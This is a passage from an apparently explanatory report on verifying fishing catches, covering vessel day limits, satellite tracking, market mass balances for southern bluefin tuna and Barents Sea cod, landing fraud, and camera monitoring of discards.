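In PNA waters this figure shows no trend since 2008, but the result depends heavily on the stock assessment. The same calculation showed a rise of about 2% a year with the 2022 assessment, and no rise after scientists revised the stock estimates in 2025. An increase of 2% a year would have made a fishing day about a third more powerful by 2024. Hoyle, reviewing many fisheries, argues that a zero rate of increase is rarely plausible over long periods. Hamer and Teears say that their indicators can't rule out an increase, because purse seine catch rates are prone to hyperstability and averages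 over the whole region could hide increases in particular fleets or countries' waters. The PNA's office, which has an interest in the answer, submitted the paper jointly with them.

Even if the catch per day is steady over the long run, the catch can vary widely from one year to the next. According to FAO figures, the catch in the members' waters fell by about a fifth, from 1.62 million tonnes in 2014 to 1.28 million in 2015. In Kiribati's waters, it dropped from about 706,000 tonnes in 2014 to 377,000 in 2017 as fish and vessels moved. Hamer and Teears describe the scheme's overall limits as relatively static in the past. A limit on days thus keeps fishing effort roughly constant, while the tonnage varies with the fish available.

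### The case for limiting days

The scheme's defenders judge it mainly as a way to manage a shared resource and earn money from it. When the members signed the Nauru Agreement, Japan, then the most important fishing nation in the region, had been playing the island countries off against one another to keep licence fees low, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific tuna fisheries* (2016). The island countries gained bargaining power by selling days from a common pool at a minimum price. The PNA says revenue rose by more than 500% in six years, according to RNZ's *PNA commits to stay with Vessel Day Scheme* (2016). Access fees totalled over $450 million in 2016 and made up 28% to 98% of government revenue in six of the nine countries and territories.

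New Zealand was promoting a catch-based system in 2016. The PNA had an outside consultancy, Toroa Strategy, compare it with the day limits, and the consultancy saw "no clear benefit" in switching then or in the near future, according to a PNA release in Talanei's *PNA Vote to Keep Vessel Day Scheme* (2016). FAO adds that none of the region's three main tuna species was overfished. It credits the day limits together with the rules of two regional bodies, so the healthy stocks do not show what the day limits achieved on their own.

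Managers who limit fishing days accept that the tonnage will vary. They have to keep checking whether vessels can catch more in a day than before, and cut the number of days if they can. The PNA still needs catch figures and stock assessments for this check, and its rules require the scheme's administrator to brief members every year on catches and any increase in fishing power.

### One day's fishing, several species

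The equation applies to each species separately. A vessel spends the same day fishing for skipjack, yellowfin and bigeye, but each species has its own stock size and catchability, so the fishing time from the vessel's track goes into three different calculations.

Small changes in how a crew fishes can alter the mix of species it catches without altering the vessel's track. Hoyle cites an estimate that changes in the bait Japanese longliners used may have roughly doubled the catchability of bigeye tuna while halving that of yellowfin. Setting the hooks deeper raised bigeye catchability by an estimated 39% between 1950 and 1990 and left yellowfin catchability almost unchanged.

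This is a weakness of the Vessel Day Scheme too. Yeeting, Weikard and colleagues (2017) note in *Stabilising cooperation through pragmatic tolerance* that purse seining for skipjack raises concern about the yellowfin and bigeye caught in the same nets. From 2014 to 2018 the catch averaged 1.41 million tonnes, made up of 76% skipjack, 20% yellowfin and 4% bigeye (about 57,000 tonnes). If the bigeye share rose from 4% to 5%, the fleet would catch a quarter more bigeye without using any extra days. Such a shift is quite possible because sets on floating objects catch a higher proportion of bigeye than sets on free-swimming schools.

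Location carries some information about species, because some keep to shallow inshore waters and others to deeper water offshore. *Fishery catch records support machine learning-based prediction of illegal fishing* (2023) used this link in reverse on the US West Coast, where the tracking rule covered only part of the fleet. The researchers trained models on trips with observers aboard to predict, from the species, weights and port on a landing record, whether the vessel had fished in state or federal waters. A track that stays inshore would make some species unlikely in the hold, but it would not give the weight of the rest, and it would help little with three kinds of tuna caught in the same net.

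### Machine learning and the missing tonnes

Machine learning can use more of a vessel's track than its speed. *Fishing operation type recognition based on multi-branch convolutional neural network using trajectory* (2025) describes models that use VMS or AIS tracks to tell fishing from sailing and to identify the kind of fishing operation. One model distinguishes fishing vessels from other ships by 17 features of their position, timing and behaviour. *Improving fishing ground estimation with weak supervision and meta-learning* (2025) uses satellite maps of sea temperature to predict where good fishing grounds lie. To train the model, the researchers treated logbook catches as strong evidence of a fishing ground, and AIS records of where and how long vessels stayed as only weak evidence.

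These models estimate fishing effort or location, not the tonnes in a particular hold. To predict tonnes, researchers would have to train a model on trips with recorded catches. Most of those records come from logbooks, so the model's estimates would omit any catch that skippers habitually leave out. Researchers could train on observed trips instead, but crews may fish differently when somebody is watching, so the estimates could be wrong for unobserved trips.

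The jack mackerel figures give a rough idea of the errors from a much simpler prediction. Suppose a verifier knew exactly how many days each fleet fished in 2015 and multiplied each fleet's days by the 2014 average catch per day across all fleets, 74.7 tonnes.

| Fleet | Vessels | Days in 2015 | Estimated catch (tonnes) | Recorded catch (tonnes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 362 | 27,000 | 29,180 | −7% |
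| European Union | 2 | 169 | 12,600 | 28,007 | −55% |
| Korea | 2 | 104 | 7,800 | 5,749 | +35% |
| Russia | 1 | 37 | 2,800 | 2,524 | +9% |
| Vanuatu | 2 | 214 | 16,000 | 21,224 | −25% |
| All fleets | 13 | 886 | 66,100 | 86,684 | −24% |

With each fleet's own average from 2014, the Korean error shrinks to 4%, but the estimate for the EU vessels is still 40% too low. The estimate for the single Russian vessel is close, but a verifier could not have known beforehand that it would be closer than the EU one. A good model would do better than this calculation because it could account for the vessel, the season and the area, but it would still have to predict from old data how good the fishing was in the current year.

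### Why a good fleet estimate does not clear a vessel

Catch estimates are usually more accurate for a fleet than for a single vessel, because some of the errors cancel out. In another invented case, 100 vessels each hold a quota of 200 tonnes, and a model's estimate for any one vessel is typically off by 50%. If the errors are independent, the percentage error shrinks with the square root of the number of vessels, to about 5% for the whole fleet. Errors that all vessels share do not cancel. If fish were unusually plentiful that year, the model would underestimate every vessel's catch, and so the fleet's.

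Even an exact fleet total would not show that each vessel complied. If 90 of the vessels catch 180 tonnes each and the other ten catch 300 each, the fleet takes 19,200 tonnes. That is under its combined quota of 20,000, but ten vessels have exceeded their own quotas by half. The model's estimate for one of those ten might be anywhere from 150 to 450 tonnes, which is too uncertain to support a fine or a prosecution.

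False declarations are also hard to see in a fleet's total. Suppose instead that all 100 vessels catch 200 tonnes each and five of them declare only half of it. The declared total falls by 2.5%, which is within the model's 5% error. A skipper who knows roughly what the model predicts can declare that amount and hide anything above it. The most skilled skippers could hide the most, because they catch more than the model predicts.

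An estimate can still help officials decide where to look. The American researchers who worked from landing records sent the records their models flagged to enforcement investigators, who reviewed each by hand. Officials could treat a gap between a vessel's tracked effort and its declared catch the same way. If a vessel fishes as many days as its neighbours, with the same gear and on the same grounds, but declares half as much, it may be underreporting or may just have a poor skipper. Weighing its next landing is an inexpensive way to find out.

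## Checking declared catch against landings, markets and trade

A catch is easiest to measure when the vessel unloads, because all the fish on board has to cross the quay, where someone other than the skipper can weigh it. The buyer also needs the weight to know what to pay, so a landing normally leaves two records, the skipper's declaration and the buyer's receipt, which an official can compare without having been at sea. A finished AI model never passes through a similar point where someone other than its developer can measure it.

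Processors, wholesalers and customs officers make further records as the fish moves through the trade. An official can use them for a mass balance, which compares what entered a system with what left it, so that a gap reveals an undeclared amount. For one country's trade in one species over a year, the sum is:

undeclared catch = (home sales + exports + increase in frozen stocks) − (declared landings + imports)

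Suppose a country's vessels declare 10,000 tonnes of a fish and its traders import another 4,000. Shops and restaurants buy 13,000 tonnes, exporters ship 3,000, and cold stores hold 500 tonnes more at the end of the year than at the start. These uses total 16,500 tonnes, but declared catch and imports total only 14,000, so 2,500 tonnes appear to be missing from the declarations. Because this gap is small compared with the two totals, a small error in either total can change it substantially. If the figure for home sales is about 5% too high, that error alone accounts for 650 of the 2,500 tonnes.

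The weights must also all be for fish in the same state, whole or gutted. Crews usually gut large tuna at sea, and New Zealand's official fishery summary, *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*, gives a factor of 1.15 for converting gilled and gutted weight to whole weight. Without this conversion, an official would undercount the catch by 1,500 tonnes for every 10,000 tonnes of gutted fish.

A balance can cover just a few ships. *Illegal fishing in Arctic waters* (Burnett, Dronova and colleagues, 2008), a report for the conservation group WWF, describes four Russian vessels that unloaded in South Korea in April 2006. Their daily catch reports added up to 5,446 tonnes, while South Korean import figures showed 7,865 tonnes, or 44% more. The account rests on media reports. The comparison is simple, but it needed a second country's import records, which the skippers could not edit.

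### The missing southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin is a large tuna found in the southern oceans that sells for high prices as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand introduced catch limits for it in 1985, and in 1993 they set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) to manage the stock. The limits did not restrict Japan's longline vessels until 1989, when the three countries cut the total by about half.

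Japan buys most of the world's southern bluefin catch, so a mass balance is feasible because officials can look for nearly all the fish in one country. In the late 1990s some people noticed that Japanese markets seemed to sell more southern bluefin than the combined national allocations allowed. An early analysis of the market figures reached the commission's scientists, but its authors withdrew it over doubts about the data. Australia presented a new comparison in 2005, and Australia and Japan then agreed to an independent review.

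The panel, which reported in 2006, compared the tuna sold in Japan's markets with Japan's declared catch plus its recorded imports. The gap came to about 178,000 tonnes for 1985 to 2005. Japan's yearly allocation was 6,065 tonnes for much of that time, so the gap equalled about 29 years' allocation. From 1990 onwards, the unreported catch exceeded the reported catch in total and was more than twice as large in some years. The commission keeps the review confidential but has published its main estimates. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008), by two scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, discusses them in detail.

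The panel could not agree on several details, so it gave two sets of estimates. Phillips and Begg (2009), in *Japanese market update 2009*, applied the panel's assumptions to later sales, showing how the method estimates catch from an auction total. The table gives their figures for the Tokyo market in 2006, in tonnes. The two cases differ in how many fish they assume the market statistics count twice, for example because a wholesaler buys a tuna at one auction and resells it at another.

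| Tokyo market, 2006 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen southern bluefin sold | 6,722 | 6,722 |
| Farmed fish (assumed 6.48%) | −436 | −436 |
| Fish counted twice (assumed 6.7% or 1.8%) | −450 | −121 |
| Wild imports (assumed 5% of the rest) | −292 | −308 |
| Fresh fish | −16 | −16 |
| Japanese catch sold in the market | 5,529 | 5,842 |
| Japanese catch sold elsewhere (assumed 15% of the total) | +976 | +1,031 |
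| Japanese catch sold through Tokyo and directly | 6,505 | 6,873 |

Phillips and Begg then did the same for Yaizu, a large fishing port, where the assumed share of double-counted fish was 64.5% in one case and 17% in the other. They assumed the two markets handled 78.96% of sales at the 14 markets the panel had studied, as in 2005, and scaled up the result. They then converted it to whole weight and added exports. Finally, because frozen tuna can stay in storage for years, they assigned 7% of each year's sales to that year's catch, 86% to the year before and 7% to the year before that.

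For fish caught in 2006, this gave 6,950 tonnes in the first case and 7,777 in the second, which is 2,638 or 3,465 tonnes more than the reported catch of 4,312 tonnes. By 2008 the gap had fallen to 1,047 or 1,601 tonnes.

### The dispute over the assumptions

Only the sales of frozen fish in the first line and the small amount of fresh fish come from market records. The other lines depend on assumed shares, and changing one of these can change the answer a great deal. If Japanese vessels sold 25% of their fish outside the markets instead of 15%, the first-case gap for 2006 would grow by about a third, to roughly 3,600 tonnes. If wild imports made up 30% of the market instead of 5%, the gap would shrink to about 800 tonnes.

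In 2008 Japan proposed such a change. It told the commission that recent data from Tokyo's Tsukiji market showed a larger share of imported and farmed tuna than the panel had assumed, which would lower the estimate of what Japanese vessels had caught. Phillips and Begg accepted that the 2005 shares might be out of date, but objected to the revision. Japan had not told other members how many wholesalers it had surveyed, or on how many days. It had left the share sold outside the markets unchanged, although a shift in one channel would probably affect the other. And if imports were as large as Japan proposed, they might exceed the imports in Japan's own customs records. This last objection is the most useful because other members can test it against published figures. Phillips and Begg recommended keeping the old shares until the members could revise them together.

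Both sides had interests in the outcome. Phillips and Begg worked for the Australian government, and Australia was competing with Japan for shares of the same stock. Reviewers also examined Australia's own catch in 2006. Australian vessels catch young tuna and fatten them in sea cages before sale. The reviewers thought the number of fish was probably right, but they could not determine whether the reported weight was, because the fish may change weight before sampling and the sample may not be typical.

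The best evidence for the market method comes from the years before the limits restricted the fleet. For 1984 to 1988, when quotas gave Japanese vessels no reason to hide fish, the panel's assumptions give an unreported catch of −3% or 7% of the reported catch. The large gap appears only after that, when the limits start to take effect. But this test also depends on the assumed shares. Polacheck and Davies point out that if more tuna had bypassed the markets than the panel assumed, there would have been a substantial, unexplained gap in the 1980s too.

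According to *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*, Japan did not accept the review's findings, and the disagreement left scientists unsure of the stock's catch history. They could not do a formal stock assessment in 2006 and instead worked through scenarios that assumed different amounts of undeclared catch.

### Which vessels caught the tuna

The panel could measure the missing fish but could not determine where they had come from, because nothing about a tuna at auction shows where or when a crew caught it. The commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners had taken a significant part of the missing fish. Polacheck and Davies looked for explanations in the fleet's records. Satellite tracks would have helped with some of these explanations much more than with others.

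One possibility is that crews fished legally but reported only part of their catch, which their vessels' tracks would not reveal. To account for the missing tonnes, their catch rates in some years would have to have been two to three times those they reported. Yet the rates recorded by observers on board tended to be slightly lower than the skippers'. Crews might deliberately catch less while being observed, but New Zealand had observers on nearly all the vessels in its waters, and Polacheck and Davies ask why a company would pay to fish there if it could catch two or three times as much in the open ocean.

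Vessels may also have fished in closed areas or out of season. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them Japanese, on a major fishing ground that Japan had closed. The official season covered at most 36% of the registered vessels' available days, which left crews plenty of time to fish outside it. Vessel tracks would be strong evidence here, because a working VMS unit on each vessel would have shown which vessels were on the closed ground each day, while the flight covered a limited area on one day.

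The remaining possibility involves a region of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan never formally closed to tuna longlining. After 1989, vessels reported far more fishing there but still very little southern bluefin. Polacheck and Davies calculated that this fishing could have produced all or much of the missing catch if crews had recorded bluefin as bigeye, a tuna that looks much the same once it is gutted and frozen. The evidence is circumstantial, since vessels may have turned to bigeye when the bluefin season closed. In either case, a vessel's track would match the positions in its logbook, because any false entry would be in the species name.

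The commission's scientific committee thought it most realistic that between 25% and 75% of the missing tuna came from fishing that the main Japanese fleet had reported. It did not have the data to narrow that range.

Japan itself found that it had exceeded its allocation of southern bluefin tuna in the 2005 season. It reported a catch of 7,855 tonnes against an allocation of 6,065, an excess of 1,790 tonnes, or 30%. CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006) contains Japan's account and describes the reforms that took effect on 1 April 2006. Japan gave each vessel its own quota, starting with 142 vessels. Crews had to tag every southern bluefin with a number and the vessel's call sign, and land their fish at one of eight ports, where government inspectors checked every landing. Buyers who knowingly handled illegal fish risked up to two years in prison, and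 a crew that committed a serious offence could lose its quota for five years. Japan also accepted a cut in its allocation to 3,000 tonnes.

The same document lists VMS among the controls that Japan already had before these reforms but gives no date for its introduction, so it is unclear how many of the vessels carried it between 1985 and 2005. If VMS was already in use during the 2005 season, it did not prevent the 1,790-tonne excess. Most of the new measures dealt with the fish and its buyers.

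The reforms make the gaps that Phillips and Begg found for 2006 to 2008 harder to explain. Inspectors were now supposed to check every landing, so either fish was still getting past them or the assumed shares were wrong. Part of the gap could also be fish caught before the reforms, which would look like new undeclared catch if traders had kept it in cold storage for longer than the calculation allows.

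### Cod from the Barents Sea

Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea, north of Scandinavia, where satellite tracking did help to produce an estimate in tonnes. In the early 2000s Russian trawlers often handed their catch to cargo ships at sea. This saves fishing time, but *Den skjulte fiskerihavna* (2024), from SKUP, a Norwegian foundation for investigative journalism, notes that it can also hide illegal fishing and was central to the Russian overfishing that Norway uncovered. The cargo ships mixed fish from several vessels and often unloaded in other countries, so neither Norway nor Russia could weigh the whole catch on its own quays.

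Aanes, Nedreaas and Ulvatn (2011), in *Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips*, set out a way to estimate the catch without seeing every landing. VMS records gave the number of trips that each fishing or transport vessel made in a year. Norway's coastguard had inspected some of those trips and recorded the weight of cod and haddock on board, from which the researchers calculated an average per trip. They also estimated how much fish each vessel could hold from its registered tonnage. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

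estimated catch = number of trips × average weight per inspected trip

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, accepted the method. For 2002 to 2008, ICES added between 15,000 and 166,000 tonnes a year to the official landings of this cod stock, an increase of 3% to 35%.

The researchers needed tracking to turn the average into a total, because inspectors boarded only some vessels and tracking supplied an independent count of all trips. Tracking also linked the estimate to particular vessels, which the tuna market data could not do.

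But the average load per trip came from inspections, and the estimate of undeclared catch is sensitive to it. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips and declares 220,000 tonnes. If inspectors find an average of 300 tonnes a trip, the undeclared catch is 80,000 tonnes. If the true average is 250, it is 30,000. With the same number of trips, an error of a sixth in the average load changes the undeclared amount by more than 60%. Aanes and colleagues assume that the inspected trips with complete records are a random sample. If the coastguard preferred to board vessels that looked heavily loaded, the average would be too high. If skippers with something to hide were less likely to have complete papers, it would probably be too low.

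Norway and Russia produced very different estimates of how far Russian vessels exceeded their 2005 cod quota. According to Burnett and colleagues, Norway's Directorate of Fisheries estimated the excess at 101,300 tonnes, or almost 50%. The directorate studied individual transfers to cargo ships and estimated the average load for each type of vessel, using coastguard and other surveillance data. Russian authorities put the excess at 20,000 to 26,000 tonnes at most. They used average daily catches and the fleet's total days at sea, along with reports from the countries where vessels landed their fish and the capacity of the transport ships they had observed. If the average daily catches came from logbooks, the Russian estimate would repeat any under-reporting in them.

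Auditors from both countries agreed in 2007 that the overfishing was "considerable" but could not agree on a figure. Two Norwegian research institutes reanalysed the directorate's data for 2005 and calculated higher totals than the directorate had. WWF, which campaigns against illegal fishing, found that Russian vessels reported up to three times as much fish per unit of effort in the Norwegian zones as in the Russian zone, where controls at sea were weaker. Cod may be larger and more plentiful in the Norwegian zones, so this comparison alone cannot prove under-reporting. But vessels also reported different catch rates with and without an observer on board.

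The excess then fell quickly. Norway's fisheries minister, quoted in FiskerForum, put cod overfishing at about 100,000 tonnes in each year from 2002 to 2005 and at 15,000 tonnes in 2008. The Norwegian Ministry of Fisheries and Coastal Affairs' *Winning the war on illegal fishing in the Barents Sea* (2013) reported a fourth year in a row with no detected overfishing of cod or haddock, based on a joint Norwegian and Russian analysis that combined satellite tracking with catch data.

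VMS data were available throughout, so tracking alone cannot explain the fall. The controls on transfers and landings did change. Countries banned transfers to cargo ships under flags of convenience (flags of states that exercise little control over the ships they register). They also strengthened port state control, in which a country checks the catch landed at its ports, even by foreign vessels. The ministry calls these port rules a major factor. Several measures were introduced at about the same time, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

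Norway and Russia still use the combined approach. The Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission calculates the total catch of shared stocks by analysing satellite tracking together with information on transport and landings. Each month the countries also exchange data on what each vessel has landed in the other country's ports.

### How fish escape the balance

Scottish skippers and fish processors evaded the check on landings at the quay. In 2012 the High Court in Glasgow sentenced skippers who had landed undeclared mackerel and herring at factories in Shetland and Peterhead in the early 2000s. The fish in the case were worth about £63 million. Investigators found concealed weighing equipment, which let a factory show officials a low weight and keep the true one for paying the skipper. The boats were large trawlers making ordinary trips to ordinary harbours, so their tracks would not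 have looked unusual. Comparing each factory's sales with its declared purchases would have been more likely to expose the fraud, unless the factory had also falsified its sales records.

The weight recorded at the quay is an independent check on the skipper only if the buyer is honest, and quotas give both of them a reason to keep a sale off the books. In 2003 Norwegian authorities found a processing plant in Troms county keeping double accounts for cod from several coastal vessels. Norwegian vessels land all their cod in Norway, which makes it easier to check than fish landed abroad, but they make more than 200,000 port calls a year. Burnett and colleagues cite an official estimate, extrapolated from inspected landings, that illegal landings by Norwegian vessels were 3–10% of the catch limit, or 7,000 to 22,000 tonnes in 2005. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, later examined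 fisheries control in the North Sea and the Skagerrak, mainly for 2013 to 2016, and concluded that cooperation on checking scales and weighing was not good enough.

Mislabelling fish leaves the total weight correct but records it under the wrong species. If a crew lands 5 tonnes of bluefin as bigeye, the skipper's declaration and the port's scale both show 5 tonnes. To detect this, officials need a separate balance for each species, or someone at the quay who can tell the two fish apart. A false description of the product can also hide catch while the weights match. In 2005 the Russian coastguard found that a Chinese cargo ship in the Bering Sea had recorded fillets of Alaska pollock as unprocessed fish. If 3 tonnes of whole fish make 1 tonne of fillets, each tonne of fillets recorded as unprocessed fish hides 2 tonnes of catch. In the Barents Sea, Spanish trawlers put boxes of cod fillets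 underneath boxes of headed and gutted cod. After police had the vessels unloaded in a Norwegian port in 2006, the undeclared catch came to 600 tonnes.

Some fish never passes through an inspected port or a recorded market. Kleiven, Olsen and Vølstad (2012), in *Total Catch of a Red-Listed Marine Species*, studied lobster on the Norwegian coast and estimated that only 24% of commercially landed lobsters went through the legal, documented market. Including recreational fishing, the total catch was nearly 14 times the official figure. An estimate based on sales records would have missed most of it. Southern bluefin was easier to track because so much of it passed through a few large auctions, but the panel still had to assume how much did not.

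Catch documents are meant to close these gaps. Each is a certificate that travels with the fish and states which vessel caught it, where, and how much, so that an importing country can refuse fish without one. Officials can also add up each vessel's documents and compare the total with its quota. At the time of the market review, the southern bluefin scheme recorded imports into Japan. Fish that Japanese vessels landed at home crossed no border, so the scheme did not cover the largest fleet in the largest market.

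A document can also be genuine and still accompany the wrong fish. If a trader has papers for 10 tonnes of cod, sells 6 tonnes without them and buys 6 undeclared tonnes as a replacement, the papers still match the cargo. Japan's numbered tags make this harder for tuna, because each tag belongs to one fish. Tagging suits fish that are large and expensive enough to justify the work, but not a hold full of mackerel. For smaller fish, officials have to check weights at each sale, which requires traders to keep records and countries to share them. According to Barents Observer's *Russia wants joint Russian-Norwegian fishery regulations*, Mikhail Odintsev of Russia's Accounts Chamber told reporters that Norway and Russia differed seriously in how they registered illegal catch and exchanged information.

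None of these checks detects discarded fish, because the crew throws it back before it reaches a scale, a market or a customs post.

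## Measuring fish thrown back at sea

A crew can sort its catch and tip the unwanted fish over the side in a few minutes, without changing course or speed. The vessel's track looks the same whether the crew threw back two tonnes or none, and checks at the quay come too late to measure what was discarded. Evidence about discards has to be collected on board, from the crew's own logbook, an observer or a camera.

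For most trips, the logbook is the only record of discards. James, Campbell and colleagues (2019) report in *Tools and Technologies for the Monitoring, Control and Surveillance of Unwanted Catches* that observers covered only 0.3% of the fishing fleet in England and Scotland in 2013. That year, patrol vessels watched 0.05% of the UK fleet's hours at sea, and aircraft watched 0.026%. Crews rarely discard while a patrol is in sight, and officers on a ship or plane could not measure the discards if they did.

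### Why a quota gives a reason to discard

Crews throw back fish that are damaged or not worth the space in the hold. A quota gives them another reason to do so, because every kilogram landed counts against it. Suppose a skipper has 500 kilograms of quota left for a species and hauls up 800, of which 300 are small fish that sell at half price. Landing everything would put the vessel 300 kilograms over. If the crew throws back the small fish and leaves them out of the logbook, the vessel's recorded catch stays within its quota, and the crew can sell the most valuable fish and keep fishing for other species. The stock may have lost 800 kilograms, but officials count 500.

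James and colleagues cite an estimate that, before the European Union began requiring crews to land their catch, discards averaged 30% of the catch of bottom-living species under quota. Fish below the minimum size made up only 30–40% of those discards. Most of the rest were fish that crews could legally have landed if they had held the quota and thought the price high enough.

Some discarding is compulsory. When researchers tested cameras in New Zealand in 2014, crews there had to throw back snapper shorter than 25 centimetres. An official who learns that a vessel discards fish therefore needs to know the species, size and amount to tell whether it has broken a rule.

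### New Zealand adds cameras to tracked vessels

New Zealand is a useful case because it introduced tracking and cameras at different times. By the end of 2019 all its commercial fishing vessels were sending position reports and daily electronic logbooks, according to a briefing to the fisheries minister, *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024). A few vessels tested cameras from November 2019, but the main programme began on 1 August 2023. It reached the last groups of vessels on 28 May 2025, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*.

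Each vessel carries two to four cameras, which send their footage ashore over the mobile network. Software matches the footage to the crew's electronic reports. Officials then review a selection of "fishing events" (one setting and hauling of the gear) and compare what they see with what the crew reported.

By 1 April 2024, 127 vessels had cameras. RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024) gives the ministry's comparison with the period from 2018 until the cameras arrived. Crews reported 46% more discards by volume and 34% more fish species in the catch. Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) gives much larger increases for protected species, with 3.5 times as many reported albatross interactions and 6.8 times as many reported dolphin captures. All these figures come from the crews' reports, not from the footage.

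The baseline includes 2018 and part of 2019, when not every vessel had an electronic logbook, so some of the rise could come from the change of logbook. A second comparison in Bolger's briefing avoids this problem by using only the period since each vessel began reporting electronically. The table shows some of its results for trawlers. The last column is the earlier average, calculated from the reported rise.

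| Species | Reported discards per tow with cameras (kg) | Change since before cameras | Implied earlier average (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiny dogfish | 44 | +36% | 32 |
| Porcupine fish | 25 | 4.6 times | 5 |
| Kingfish | 7.7 | 9.5 times | 0.8 |
| Rough skate | 2.4 | 2.6 times | 0.9 |
| Snapper | 2.1 | 12.8 times | 0.2 |

Reported discards rose by the largest multiples for fish that crews had hardly reported before. Reported snapper discards from set nets rose 250-fold, but only from about 5 grams per haul to 1.3 kilograms. By weight, the 36% rise for dogfish was larger than the 9.5-fold rise for kingfish. Seafood New Zealand, the industry body, fairly objects that such percentages are misleading without the quantities involved.

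### What the rise shows about discards

Crews reported more once they had cameras on board, although officials had known for years where these vessels were. Jeremy Helson, the chief executive of Seafood New Zealand, expected the increase and told RNZ that it came mostly from people being "much more vigilant" with cameras on their vessels. He said seasonal changes probably played a part too, since the figures covered only some months of the year. Greenpeace's *Cameras reveal mass underreporting of dolphin albatross and fish bycatch* treats the same figures as proof of concealment. Both explanations imply that the earlier logbooks were incomplete. The figures cannot separate carelessness from intent, but that distinction doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know how much fish was missing.

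The new reports do not show the true amount of discards either. If crews fished the same way and threw back the same amount as before, the old logbooks recorded 100 kilograms for every 146 now reported, so they missed at least 32% of discards. The true share would be higher if the new reports are still too low, and a trial before the rollout suggests they might be. In 2014, five snapper trawlers carried cameras while their skippers recorded discards by weight, and four of the skippers still recorded 20–30% less than reviewers estimated from the footage (Pria, Pierre and colleagues, 2016, *Using Electronic Monitoring to Document Snapper Discards and Validate Catch effort Data*). If crews now report 75 kilograms of every 100 they discard, 146 reported kilograms represent about 195 discarded, and the old logbooks recorded only about half of the true amount.

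Actual discards may also have changed. Crews with cameras might avoid grounds with many unwanted fish, and young snapper may have been more common in one year than another. Early figures for rare animals are particularly unstable. In February 2024 Bolger reported 2.5 times as many dolphin captures as before the cameras, and by April the figure was 6.8 times. It was still 6.1 times in April 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*, so the change in reporting has lasted.

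The footage is a better test of the logbooks, because reviewers can look for animals that the crew left out. From October to December 2025, cameras on 222 vessels recorded 13,839 fishing events, and officials reviewed 3,169 of them. Fisheries New Zealand found that crews had reported 93% of the protected-species captures that the reviewers saw. A paper on New Zealand's tuna fleets for the WCPFC gives 97% for 2025. These rates are high, but they cover birds and mammals, which are large, rare and easy to recognise. Fisheries New Zealand's quarterly report contains no matching rate for the weight of discarded fish.

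The cameras also do not cover most of the country's catch. Trawlers longer than 32 metres are exempt because they often carry observers, and deepwater vessels take about three quarters of the fish by weight. The inshore vessels due to carry cameras caught about 65,000 of 324,000 tonnes, or a fifth, in the 2022/23 fishing year.

### Kept and discarded fish on Australian longliners

The Australian tuna fishery that checks its cameras against vessel positions has required cameras on its longliners since July 2015. Emery and colleagues compared what reviewers counted on the footage with what skippers wrote in their logbooks for 2,226 sets (each set is one laying and hauling of the line) over the next five years. The fishery's managers aim to review at least 10% of each vessel's sets, chosen at random, and at least one a month.

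The table gives the difference between the two counts as a percentage of their average. The last column covers only the sets in which at least one source recorded a discard of that species, and shows how often the other source recorded none.

| Species | Kept fish | Discarded fish | Only one source recorded discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albacore | camera 6% higher | logbook 44% higher | 60% of sets |
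| Bigeye tuna | camera 1% higher | logbook 66% higher | 75% |
| Southern bluefin tuna | under 1% | logbook 37% higher | 36% |
| Swordfish | camera 6% higher | under 1% | 50% |
| Yellowfin tuna | camera 2% higher | logbook 90% higher | 62% |
| Striped marlin | under 1% | logbook 119% higher | 79% |

Logbooks and camera records nearly agree on kept fish. They agree much less on discards, and the logbook usually shows more fish. Logbooks record an average of about three discarded yellowfin per set, while cameras record little more than one. An official looking for concealment would expect the logbooks to show fewer. Part of the gap is probably because reviewers name a species only if they can see enough of its distinguishing features, and otherwise enter a group such as mixed tuna. An earlier study of the same fishery found that reviewers failed to identify discarded fish more often than kept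 fish. So a fish logged as yellowfin can appear in the camera record as mixed tuna. Emery and colleagues therefore treat neither count as the true one.

The fleet averages also hide differences between vessels. A few vessels reported no discards or bycatch, although reviewers had seen both on their footage, while others matched the cameras exactly for some species. Because many skippers record more discards than the cameras can see, the average can hide a skipper who records none. Emery and colleagues therefore recommend judging logbooks vessel by vessel. The reviewing company sends each operator a comparison of its logbook and footage, and passes signs of gross misreporting to the authority's compliance team.

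The camera and logbook can agree and still be wrong if both missed the same fish. But if the footage shows a crew member throwing fish back and the logbook records none, the footage contradicts the logbook directly, without relying on averages or assumed catch rates.

### Europe's duty to land the catch

The European Union tried to end discards by law. Its Landing Obligation requires crews to bring ashore fish of the regulated species, with some exemptions, and to count it against quota. A skipper without enough quota still has as strong a motive to discard as before, and recording discards honestly may now mean admitting an offence. James and colleagues add that crews had been legally required to record discards above 50 kilograms since 2011, but that authorities had largely not enforced this.

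Observers could not easily fill the gap. James and colleagues cite evidence that crews in Europe behaved differently with an observer aboard, particularly after the duty came into force. The data therefore became less reliable just when officials needed them to see whether the duty was working, and it is hard to say how far discards fell. Countries with older discard bans have the same problem. Iceland compares logbooks with harbour weights, auction receipts, processors' reports and exports, but this comparison misses fish thrown back before the first weighing. In 2019 neither Iceland nor Norway had a large independent programme at sea to measure what crews threw back.

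European countries have tested cameras since 2008, mostly on vessels that received something in return, such as extra quota or more days at sea. In one Danish trial, reviewers audited 2,836 hauls from 12 vessels. James and colleagues conclude that skippers' figures can broadly agree with the footage if the instructions are clear and someone checks regularly. But the crews had agreed to be filmed, so the trials are weaker evidence about skippers who would refuse.

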